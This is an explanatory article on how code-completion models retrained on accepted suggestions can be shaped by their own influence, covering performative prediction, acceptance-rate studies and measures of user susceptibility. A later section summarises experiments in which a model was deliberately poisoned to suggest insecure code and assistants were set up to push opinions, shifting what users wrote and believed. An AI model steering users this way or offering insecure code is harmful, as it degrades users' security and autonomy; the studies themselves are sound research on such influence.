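# Whose choices shape a suggestion model retrained on what its users accept

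## How an assistant comes to be trained on choices it influenced

Code completion assistants, such as GitHub Copilot, suggest text to programmers as they type, usually inside a code editor. The suggestions come from a suggestion model, a language model that predicts what text is likely to come next. Similar assistants offer to finish sentences in e-mail and word processors. Some of the companies behind these products now train new versions of the model on records of what users did with earlier suggestions. These records are valuable because they come from real work. But a suggestion may have changed what the user wrote, in which case the new model is trained partly on choices that the previous model influenced.

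### From a keystroke to a training example

In VS Code, a code editor from Microsoft, an inline suggestion appears as dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor. It may finish the current line or add a whole block of code. The programmer can press Tab to accept it, Escape to dismiss it, or a key combination to take only the next word, or can ignore it and keep typing. A newer kind of suggestion is a change elsewhere in the file. For example, after the programmer renames a variable once, Copilot offers to rename it everywhere.

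*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) lists the events that Copilot logged at the time. The plugin counted each suggestion it showed and each one the programmer accepted. The acceptance rate, which is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept, was 27 percent in that data. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) gives about 30 percent for an assistant from JetBrains, which makes code editors. Copilot also checked after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds whether the accepted text was still there, either untouched or "mostly unchanged", meaning that the programmer had altered less than a third of it. A suggestion that someone accepts and then deletes therefore looks different in the log from one that survives for ten minutes. Kept code is the code that remains after programmers have accepted, edited and ignored suggestions.

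Ziegler and colleagues used these events to study productivity. In March 2026, GitHub announced that it would train on them for individual Copilot users. From 24 April, unless a user opted out, the company would train on suggestions the user had accepted or modified, along with the surrounding code, comments, file names and other context. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excluded business and enterprise accounts. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reported higher acceptance rates in several programming languages.

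The announcement doesn't describe the training method. The simplest one would take the file as it stood when the suggestion appeared, treat the text the programmer ended up with as the right answer, and adjust the model to make that text more probable. If a programmer would have written `userName` but is indifferent and accepts the assistant's suggestion of `user_name`, the training set gains an example in favor of `user_name`. The example doesn't show what the programmer would have typed alone.

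Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor, a rival editor, feeds acceptances and rejections into the next training step within about two hours. For its model of next edits, GitHub began with editing sessions from internal volunteers, then had a large reasoning model grade the suggestions. Ordinary users were involved only at the end, when GitHub compared how often they accepted or hid suggestions from the most promising candidate models on live requests. Their choices then decide which candidate is released, even if none of their code enters the training data.

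### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) set out the theory of this kind of loop, a branch of machine learning also called performative prediction. In its opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with the same main title, traces the worry that predictions change outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would make it wrong by changing what people did. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered this worry by showing that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after it is published.

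Standard theory assumes that training data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with D(θ), the distribution of data that people produce while the model with parameters θ is in use. For a code assistant, D(θ) can stand for the kept code of users who have been looking at suggestions from θ. Retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average loss ℓ(z; θ) on data z drawn from D(θₜ).

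The company deploys a model, collects the resulting data, chooses as its next model the one with the smallest error (the loss, ℓ) on those data, and repeats the process. A model is a stable point, or "performatively stable", if deploying it and retraining on the resulting data produces the same model.

Retraining does not always reach such a point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does, from any start, when

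ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit. The quantity γ measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and a larger γ means that a change in the data moves the next model less. And β measures how much the loss's gradient with respect to the parameters can change when the data change. After a round of retraining, the difference between two models is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. If that factor is below 1, the distance to the stable point shrinks by at least that factor every round.

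When the condition does not hold, retraining may never settle, even in simple cases. Perdomo and colleagues describe a population whose outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. A model repeatedly retrained on this population alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues showed in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) that γ/β is also a sharp threshold for training by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps.

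Real systems may not often meet the condition. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the restrictions on model influence "patently false in practice", since people often act on a cutoff, as when a doctor treats every patient above a certain risk. When a model's influence exceeds the condition's limit, a single stable model may not exist, or may be intractable to compute. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) instead let the company switch at random among several models, and they prove that a suitable mixture is stable however people respond. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion is also a yes-or-no decision, but across many programmers and suggestions, the share of kept code that follows one convention may well change smoothly with the model. The example below assumes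 that it does.

### One group of identical users

Suppose programmers choose between two naming conventions, A (`userName`) and B (`user_name`), and θ is the share of the time the suggestion model proposes A. A user's own preference, b, is the share of the time that user would write A with no suggestions on the screen. Susceptibility, s, is how far suggestions pull what the user keeps away from the own preference and toward the model, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The share of A in the kept code is then

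(1 − s)b + sθ.

The formula is an assumption about behavior. It has the same form as the Friedkin-Johnsen model of social influence, which *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes. In that model, each person's expressed opinion mixes a fixed private opinion with the opinions of neighbors, and a susceptibility between 0 and 1 sets the proportions. Experiments have supported the model in small and medium-sized groups, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017). But those experiments studied people influencing one another, and programmers may not respond to a completion tool in the same linear way.

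In this example, b = 0.3, s = 0.5 and the first model has θ = 0.9. These figures and those in the table below are illustrative and do not come from any assistant. Without suggestions, the users would write A 30 percent of the time, while the model proposes it 90 percent of the time. The share of A in the code they keep is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. A new model that matches this code proposes A 60 percent of the time, and the next two rounds give 0.45 and 0.375. Each round halves the distance between the model's rate and the users' own rate of 0.3.

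The reason is visible in the formula. Subtract b from the kept code and what remains is s(θ − b), so one round of retraining multiplies the gap between the model and the own preference by s. For any s below 1 the gap dies away, and the only stable point is θ = b. (With squared error as the loss, γ equals β and ε equals s, so the general condition reduces to s < 1.)

| Susceptibility | Model after 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Rounds until within 0.01 of b |
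|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.306 | 0.301 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.786 | 0.737 | 39 |

When all users are alike, susceptibility slows the model's approach to the stable point but doesn't move that point. The exception is s = 1, where users reproduce whatever they see. The model then stays at its starting value of 0.9, and it would have stayed at any other starting value too.

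Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a general version of this result. If the outcome is the sum of a fixed signal and the model's own prediction multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, each round of retraining multiplies the gap to the stable point by that same number. The same holds for a language model that learns to predict the next token from a mixture of fresh and model-generated text. Hardt closes with the example of a platform where clicks are determined 90 percent by the platform's ranking and 10 percent by the item's quality, and repeated training still eventually settles on quality.

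How long "eventually" takes depends on how often the model is retrained. At a susceptibility of 0.9, the example needs 39 rounds. A company that retrained every two hours would complete them in a little over three days. GitHub shipped three updates of its next-edit model in the year of its launch, and at that pace 39 rounds take 13 years, by which time the programmers' tastes will have changed. Keeping old data in the training pool makes the gap shrink even more slowly. Hardt shows that it then shrinks as a power of the number of rounds, so in the example with s = 0.5, halving it takes four times as many rounds.

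The assumption that b stays fixed is shakier. *code_transformed* (2025) found that snake_case names (convention B) were becoming more common in C and C++ projects on GitHub, matching the style of code from language models, and suggests that the models may be gradually reshaping how people write. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compared projects created in September 2025 and found that those with detectable traces of language models made more use of the style already dominant in their programming language. Both findings are associations, and neither shows whether programmers kept a suggestion or changed their taste. The difference matters because if b drifts toward θ, the loop can end somewhere between the original preference and the first model. Nobody appears to have measured the stable point of a deployed assistant.

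### A stable model need not be the best one

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about. The best model, which Perdomo and colleagues call "performatively optimal", has the lowest loss when each candidate is tested on the data that it would itself bring about. The two can differ, as the naming example shows. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, and the model is scored by its squared error on each choice, the average error at the stable point of 0.3 is 0.21. A model that never proposes A reduces the share of A in the kept code to 15 percent and has an average error of only 0.15, because it makes its users' choices more uniform and so easier to predict. With the logarithmic loss that is usual for language models, the optimum is near 0.1, still well below what the users would write on their own.

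A model can reach a low loss by fitting what people do, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving people toward something easier to fit, which they call steering. So the "best" model in this technical sense doesn't necessarily serve users well, and in the naming example the stable model serves them better. In other cases, a stable model can be bad for the company. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a problem in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all after deployment. Data collected at a stable point don't reveal this, hence the echo chamber in the title. Researchers still often aim for stability, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives practical reasons: a stable model is easier to find and certify, and ordinary retraining is enough to look for one.

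### When users differ

Users differ in how readily they accept suggestions and in their own preferences. Less experienced developers tend to accept more, and *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions went to developers who had accepted a larger share in the past. If users with different preferences share one suggestion model, its single θ cannot equal everybody's b, so retraining has to produce a compromise. The influence share of a user or group is the weight that its own preference has in that compromise. Susceptibility dropped out of the one-group result because the same factor, 1 − s, multiplied every term. When s differs between users, it may not drop out, so it can shift the stable point.

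The most easily influenced users accept more suggestions, so they supply more of the accepted code, and a company guided by its acceptance rate will count them among its most satisfied customers. But the code they send back is mostly the model's own proposal and contains little of what they would have written alone. It is therefore unclear whether the large volume of their data shifts the stable point far toward them or hardly at all.

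## Which developers accept more suggestions

Less experienced developers accept slightly more autocomplete suggestions, though the gap depends on what counts as experience. The evidence comes mainly from GitHub Copilot records from 2022 to 2024, when Copilot was chiefly an autocomplete tool. The pattern seems to reverse with coding agents, which write and edit code from a description of a task.

### Autocomplete

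The largest set of figures comes from GitHub. Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023), in *Sea Change in Software Development*, examined the logs of 934,533 Copilot users from the product's first year on general release. They sorted developers into fifths by the average number of actions each had taken in GitHub repositories before starting to use Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9 percent of suggestions and the most active fifth 26.2 percent. The comparison left out anyone with no earlier activity on GitHub, so it offers little evidence about complete beginners.

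GitHub activity is a loose measure of experience. A programmer with twenty years at a bank that keeps its code off GitHub would count among the least active, while a student who uploads homework every evening might count among the most active. Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, and his co-authors also interpreted the gap as a larger productivity benefit for less experienced developers, because earlier surveys had found that people who accept more suggestions report being more productive, but the acceptance rates don't depend on that interpretation.

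Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, had better information about who the developers were. Their paper, since published in *Management Science*, combines three trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to some developers before others, in random order. Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels. Its trial began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, most in the United States. Microsoft opened Copilot to the control group the following April, and the researchers kept observing both groups for another year.

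Cui and colleagues divided the Microsoft developers by tenure (time at the company), job level, and the number of pull requests each had completed before the trial. A pull request is a batch of changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main code. The median tenure was somewhere between two and four years.

| Study | Measure | Lower group accepts | Higher group accepts | p-value of the gap |
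|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmke and colleagues | Earlier GitHub activity, bottom and top fifths | 31.9% | 26.2% | – |
| Cui and colleagues | Tenure at Microsoft | 25.4% | 24.3% | 0.14 |
| Cui and colleagues | Job level | 25.2% | 24.7% | 0.51 |
| Cui and colleagues | Earlier pull requests | 25.9% | 24.2% | 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups accepted at the same rate. Chance could easily explain the difference between junior and senior staff, and it could plausibly explain the difference by tenure. Microsoft randomly assigned access to Copilot, but not seniority or tenure, so these are ordinary differences between people who chose to use the tool.

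The two clearer gaps, in GitHub activity and in earlier pull requests, concern how much code a developer had been producing rather than how much the developer knows. Cui and colleagues mention that more senior managers at these companies are less likely to write code, so the low-output group probably includes some people who know a great deal but rarely program. They might accept a suggestion to avoid looking up half-forgotten syntax. No row in the table measures years of programming. Tenure covers only time at the company, so a veteran whom Microsoft hired last month counts as a newcomer.

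Experience with the tool itself seems to raise acceptance. Dohmke and colleagues found that users accepted about 30 percent of suggestions in their first three months and more after that, with no sign of leveling off after six months. Some of that rise could come from dissatisfied users quitting, but if the rest comes from experience with Copilot, a new programmer who has used it for a year may accept often both because they are new to programming and because they are used to the tool.

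### From acceptance rates to shares of the data

If a company trains on accepted suggestions, a group's share of the training data depends on how many of its members use the tool and how often they accept suggestions. At Microsoft, short-tenure and long-tenure developers differed more in use than in acceptance. By the end of Cui and colleagues' study period, 81.6 percent of short-tenure developers had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1 percent of long-tenure developers. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), which estimated how much of the code on GitHub came from AI up to the end of 2024, also found higher adoption among less experienced programmers.

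The two differences can be combined in a rough illustration. Suppose that the short-tenure and long-tenure groups are equally large and that Copilot shows every user the same number of suggestions. For each 100 suggestions per user, the average member of each group, including those who never tried the tool, then accepts

short tenure: 0.816 × 25.4 = 20.7
long tenure: 0.721 × 24.3 = 17.5

Short-tenure developers supply about 54 percent of accepted suggestions (20.7 of every 38.2). Most of this modest excess over half comes from their higher adoption rate. If both groups adopted the tool at the same rate, the difference in acceptance rates would give short-tenure developers only 51 percent. The same calculation by job level, with adoption rates of 79.2 percent for junior developers and 74.4 percent for senior developers, gives juniors 52 percent.

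Short-tenure developers were also more likely to keep using Copilot after the first month, which would push their share a little higher. But the assumption that everyone sees the same number of suggestions could easily be wrong by enough to reverse the result. If each long-tenure user saw 18 percent more suggestions than each short-tenure user, the two groups would supply equal numbers of accepted suggestions.

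The same problem is worse for the GitHub figures. The most active fifth of developers would accept as many suggestions as the least active fifth if they were shown 22 percent more. They very likely see more than that, since they did the most on GitHub before they had Copilot. The developers with the lowest acceptance rate may therefore supply the most accepted code.

Developers can differ greatly in how much they use these tools. According to Cursor, the most engaged tenth of its users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, over four weeks in 2026. The average member of that tenth used about 17 times as many tokens as the average member of the rest. Tokens are an imperfect measure of accepted code, because an agent uses many of them to read files and run commands. Heavy users are also not necessarily experienced programmers. Still, a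 17-fold difference in usage matters far more to the makeup of a training set than the 1.2-fold difference in acceptance rate between GitHub's least and most active users.

### Coding agents

In November 2024 Cursor added an agent to its editor. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, reads documentation, runs commands and proposes changes, which the developer can accept or reject. One decision may cover many lines in several files, so an acceptance rate for agents can't be compared directly with the 24 to 32 percent in the table.

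Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago analyzed how 86,665 developers at 1,000 organizations used Cursor. The newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership summarizes the results in *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code at a 6 percent higher rate. The difference remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, however, less experienced developers were more likely to accept suggestions, as in the Copilot records.

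If the 6 percent is a proportional difference, it is about as modest as the difference at Microsoft. Two equal groups, one a standard deviation above average experience and the other a standard deviation below, would be 13 years apart. If both used the agent equally, the more experienced group would supply roughly 53 percent of the accepted agent code.

Experience may work in opposite directions for autocomplete tools and agents because users give instructions only to agents. An autocomplete tool guesses from the code around the cursor, so a programmer's skill comes in mostly when judging the guess. A skilled programmer may find more to reject, or may be able to type the line just as quickly. An agent works from a request, so a skilled user can improve the proposal by writing a better request.

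For each additional standard deviation of experience, developers in Sarkar's analysis of 77,024 messages were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent a planning message before asking it to write code, and 0.8 points less likely to ask it to explain code. Users who planned first had higher acceptance rates overall.

Planning alone can't account for much of the gap, though. Even if planning first doubled a user's acceptance rate, a 1.6-point increase in planning would raise the average rate by at most 1.6 percent, well short of 6. More plausibly, planning goes along with a general ability to break up a task and state clearly what the result should be. Another possible reason, according to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's post about the study, is that senior developers may be more confident in evaluating and managing the agent's changes. That could raise or lower their acceptance rate,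 since someone who judges code well also catches more mistakes.

Later evidence from another agent fits the explanation about instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner.

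Novices reached verified success, meaning firm evidence such as passing tests or committed work, in 15 percent of sessions. Users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28 to 33 percent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. A novice's prompt typically produced about 600 words of output, and an expert's about 3,200.

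Anthropic could not see whether people kept the code afterward, so success is only a rough substitute for acceptance. The expertise ratings are also partly circular, because the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a session that goes badly can make its user look less expert.

#### Designers, and people who hand over the whole job

One of Sarkar's results fits the explanation poorly. Designers, who traditionally write little code, accepted the agent's code 14 percent more often than software engineers did. Sarkar estimates that this difference equals the effect of about 15 years of experience. Designers may ask for changes whose results they can check on the screen, or they may not see what an engineer would object to in the code. The acceptance rate would be the same in either case, which is one reason it is a poor measure of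 how much a suggestion influenced the user.

The same uncertainty appears in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Overall, 59.4 percent of the code that agents produced reached a commit, a saved version of the project. The share was 65.0 percent in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, and 55.9 percent where person and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues caution that people who leave everything to the agent may be getting better code or may be checking it less.

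That gap is about 16 percent in relative terms, larger than the one Sarkar found for 13 years of experience, so how much of the job people hand over may matter more than how long they have been programming. Familiarity with the agent probably matters too. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, writes that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that more experienced users of the tool give it more freedom.

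#### Who takes up agents

Adoption produced most of the tilt in the Microsoft illustration, and it matters for agents too. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, when the company was introducing agents that run in a text terminal. Engineers who already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try GitHub's Copilot CLI, and the heaviest users had 83 percent higher odds of trying it than non-users. But among engineers who tried it, existing Copilot users had 12 to 15 percent lower odds of continuing to use it.

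Engineers who had been producing more code were also more likely to try the agent. Those with at least two pull requests a week had 34 percent higher odds of trying it than those with none. Colleagues' use of the tool had the strongest influence. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager already used it, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as if none did. An agent's early data may therefore come disproportionately from particular teams and reflect whatever coding conventions those teams share.

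### How far the rule holds

In both of these studies, developers who had been less active accepted more autocomplete suggestions. The pattern is weaker for people new to a company, and job level made almost no difference. For agents, the best evidence on acceptance suggests the opposite, but it comes from one company's product soon after launch. Nobody appears to have published acceptance rates by experience for the agents of 2026, which are much more capable.

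A 2025 trial gives reasons for caution about the reversal. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 developers who mostly used Cursor. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that they accepted less than 44 percent of the AI's output, though the trial had no novices to compare them with.

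Developers' attitudes toward working with AI don't match Sarkar's acceptance figures either. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked programmers to rate their work with and without AI on 26 items. Those with at least five years' experience rated working with AI lower than working without it, while those with less experience rated the two about the same. Experienced developers may accept much of an agent's code and still prefer to write their own.

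Project maintainers may also reject code that a developer has accepted from a model. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and Malik, 2026) compared 22,953 pull requests from 1,719 people who code with agents. Maintainers accepted pull requests from less experienced developers at a 31 percent lower rate and left about four and a half times as many review comments on them. If a company trained on code that passed review, maintainers' rejections would reduce novices' share of the training data by more than the acceptance gaps at Microsoft would have increased it.

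The balance between autocomplete and agents is also shifting. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which matched the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, found that autocomplete increased commits by 40 percent. The cumulative increase was 140 percent with interactive agents added, and 180 percent with autonomous agents added too. As agents produce more of the code, the preferences of experienced and productive developers are likely to make up more of the data companies can train on, regardless of what the older autocomplete figures imply.

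## Why a high acceptance rate does not show that a user is easily influenced

Acceptance rates are weak evidence of who is easily influenced, because they depend on usefulness and selectivity as well as susceptibility. Usefulness is how often the assistant offers something the user wants. Selectivity is how much more often the user accepts suggestions that fit their own preference than suggestions that don't. Susceptibility is how far suggestions change what the user keeps. A developer with a high acceptance rate may simply have an assistant that often suggests what they want.

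### Two programmers who accept 30 percent

Suppose that two programmers, on their own, would each write convention A (`userName`) 30 percent of the time and convention B the rest of the time, and that the model proposes A 90 percent of the time regardless of what the programmer intends. Of every 100 suggestions, about 34 then match the programmer's intention, 27 with A and 7 with B. A selective programmer accepts 30 suggestions, all from those 34. An indiscriminate programmer also accepts 30 of the 100, but without regard to whether they match.

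| | Selective | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of 34 that fit | 30 | 10 |
| Accepts, of 66 that don't fit | 0 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of A in kept code | 30% | 48% |
| Susceptibility | 0 | 0.3 |

The selective programmer saves some typing and ends up with the same code as before. The share of A in the indiscriminate programmer's code rises from 30 to 48 percent, three-tenths of the way to the model's 90 percent.

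More generally, let m be the share of suggestions that fit, f the share of fitting suggestions that the user accepts, and u the share of the others that the user accepts. Then

acceptance rate = m·f + (1 − m)·u
selectivity = f − u
susceptibility = u.

Only the suggestions that don't fit can change the code, so susceptibility is the acceptance rate for those alone. The overall acceptance rate can rise even while susceptibility stays at zero. For example, if the model started proposing A only 30 percent of the time, 58 of every 100 suggestions would fit, and the selective programmer's acceptance rate would rise to 51 percent.

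The equation for susceptibility assumes that suggestions affect code only when someone accepts them. But a rejected completion can still remind a developer of a half-forgotten function name, as *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) points out. Because people also delete what they have accepted, *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) proposes a stricter "strong acceptance" rate, which excludes suggestions that users later delete or heavily modify. This rate better measures how much suggested code survives, but it wouldn't distinguish between the two programmers above, who both keep everything they accept.

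A low acceptance rate does not prove good judgment either. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a literature review, cites evidence that developers sometimes reject correct code because it is complex or comes without an explanation.

### Indian and American writers

A difference in acceptance rates between groups is hard to interpret, as an experiment on writing shows. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one about a favorite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 65 of them to receive inline suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the others wrote without suggestions.

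In an average task, Indians accepted 25 percent of suggestions and Americans 19 percent. Text from the assistant made up 53 percent of the average Indian essay and 42 percent of the average American one. Yet the suggestions don't seem to have suited the Indian participants better. The model always proposed pizza or sushi as the first dish and Christmas as the first festival, and the first celebrity it proposed was never the one an Indian participant wrote about. Each accepted suggestion also sped up Indians' writing less than Americans'. But Agarwal and colleagues note that people writing in a second language may find help with phrasing more appealing, which would make the suggestions useful in a different way.

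Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 percent of tasks, compared with 59.4 percent for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions fit Indians less well, but the evidence is weak. People who accept more suggestions have more chances to modify one. The significance test also treated 100 resamplings of the same essays as independent data. With 144 Indian and 116 American essays, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

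The evidence that the suggestions changed the writing is stronger. The average similarity between Indian and American essays, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both had suggestions. The assistant moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing (a standardized effect of 0.22) more than it moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing (0.12). A classifier trained to tell the two nationalities apart was right for 90.6 percent of unaided essays and 83.5 percent of assisted ones. For the leave requests alone, which didn't call for dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since the assistant reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

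Even so, this doesn't show that the Indian participants were more susceptible. In the naming example, suggestions move what a user keeps by s(θ − b), the user's susceptibility times the distance between the model and the user. GPT-4o's defaults were closer to American habits, so Americans who were just as susceptible would have moved less. The experiment also can't rank individuals by susceptibility, because it doesn't show what each person who received suggestions would have written without them.

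### Assistants with an opinion

Researchers can measure influence more directly by choosing which opinion the suggestions favor and checking whether users' writing shifts toward it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others wrote with an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to generate text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges classified the opinion in each sentence.

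People who wrote with an assistant that favored or criticized social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's view. Yet they wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. About one in four accepted nothing. Those who probably already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text, so a high acceptance rate was partly a sign of existing agreement.

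Some participants may have accepted suggestions to finish quickly. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts written in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38 on average. But the difference was still 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences.

The assistants also affected participants' answers to a survey they took afterward. In the control group, 35 percent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant. If naming habits work the same way, a suggestion may change a programmer's own preference, b, as well as the code they keep that day.

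Later research by some of the same people found that suggestions influenced even users who accepted none of them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman and his team had more than 2,500 participants write about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those who saw suggestions from a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of its text.

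*Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that suggestions influence writers by drawing their attention to one way of framing the issue, which affects what they think of next. The study could not strictly establish cause, and it too used an assistant with strong opinions. Programmers might be influenced less on naming conventions than writers are on the death penalty because the topic is less engaging, or they might give way more easily because they care less.

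### Wrong and insecure suggestions

Researchers have tested influence on programmers with deliberately bad suggestions. Oh et al. (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave 30 professional developers three security-related tasks. Ten had a tool that generates code from a description, ten had a completion tool, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had trained the model behind both tools to suggest insecure code. The group without a tool matters for interpreting the generation tool's results.

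| Security flaw | Developers who used the insecure suggestion | Insecure code with the tool | Insecure code without a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 90% | 100% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 80% | 11% |
| Database (SQL) injection | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 70% | 20% |

Nine of the ten developers with the tool used the insecure database code it suggested. But nine of the ten without a tool wrote code with the same weakness, so the suggestion made no difference to how often the code was insecure. Eight of the ten with the tool used the weak encryption mode it suggested, compared with one of the nine who finished that task without a tool. Developers accepted the two suggestions at nearly the same rate, but only the encryption suggestion changed the outcome. Although the groups were tiny, the difference between 80 and 11 percent is large even for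 groups of this size.

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 55 first-year programming students. Their completion tool occasionally suggested a line that clearly didn't fit, such as one that lowered a counter when the student needed to raise it. The students didn't know these lines were a test. Those who more often accepted suggestions with Tab and left them unchanged were much more likely to accept the bad lines, with a correlation of 0.73.

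This is the best evidence here that a high acceptance rate can be a warning sign, but the correlation overstates the link. Someone who accepts more of everything will accept more bad lines, and the ten students who never pressed Tab had little chance to fail. A measure of selectivity would subtract each student's acceptance rate for bad lines from their rate for good ones. The acceptance rate also barely predicted how well students did on the task (−0.10).

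Students do much better when they expect mistakes and can see them. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) inserted small bugs into correct AI code for 917 students in an introductory course. The instructors had warned the students to check the code, and automatic tests showed when it failed. When the first code a student received contained an inserted bug, the student edited it directly 68 percent of the time, and 92 percent of those edits led to a working program before the student asked the AI again. But tests wouldn't catch an unwanted naming convention, because the program runs equally well whichever convention it uses.

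#### Does experience protect people?

The few studies that compare users by experience disagree. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, developers with less than four years' experience seemed to write slightly more secure code than the others, but the correlation with experience was not significant. Security specialists did no better overall than other developers. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a small study of debugging, concludes that experts can often recognize and ignore a false answer, while novices are at serious risk of being misled.

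Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers solve a JavaScript problem alone and then revise their solution after seeing one from ChatGPT. All but seven changed their code. Expertise had no significant effect on how closely the final version resembled the AI's. But this measure also counts any resemblance that existed before the programmer saw the AI's solution, and it doesn't capture naming style. Every AI solution was correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether experts are better at rejecting bad ones.

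Less experienced developers' slightly higher acceptance of autocomplete suggestions is therefore not good evidence that they are more susceptible.

### Hiding suggestions at random

An assistant could separate usefulness, selectivity and susceptibility by hiding some suggestions at random. Whenever a suggestion is ready, the software would decide by the equivalent of a coin toss whether to show it, and record its text either way. The cases with hidden suggestions reveal what the user writes unaided, and how often that matches what the model would have proposed. Comparing the user's speed and errors with and without suggestions gives a fuller measure of usefulness. Susceptibility is

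s = (K₁ − K₀) / (θ − K₀),

where K₁ is the share of A in the user's kept code when suggestions appear, and K₀ is the share when they are hidden. For the indiscriminate programmer, this is (0.48 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.3. For the selective one, it is zero. The calculation includes the effect of suggestions that a user reads but doesn't accept.

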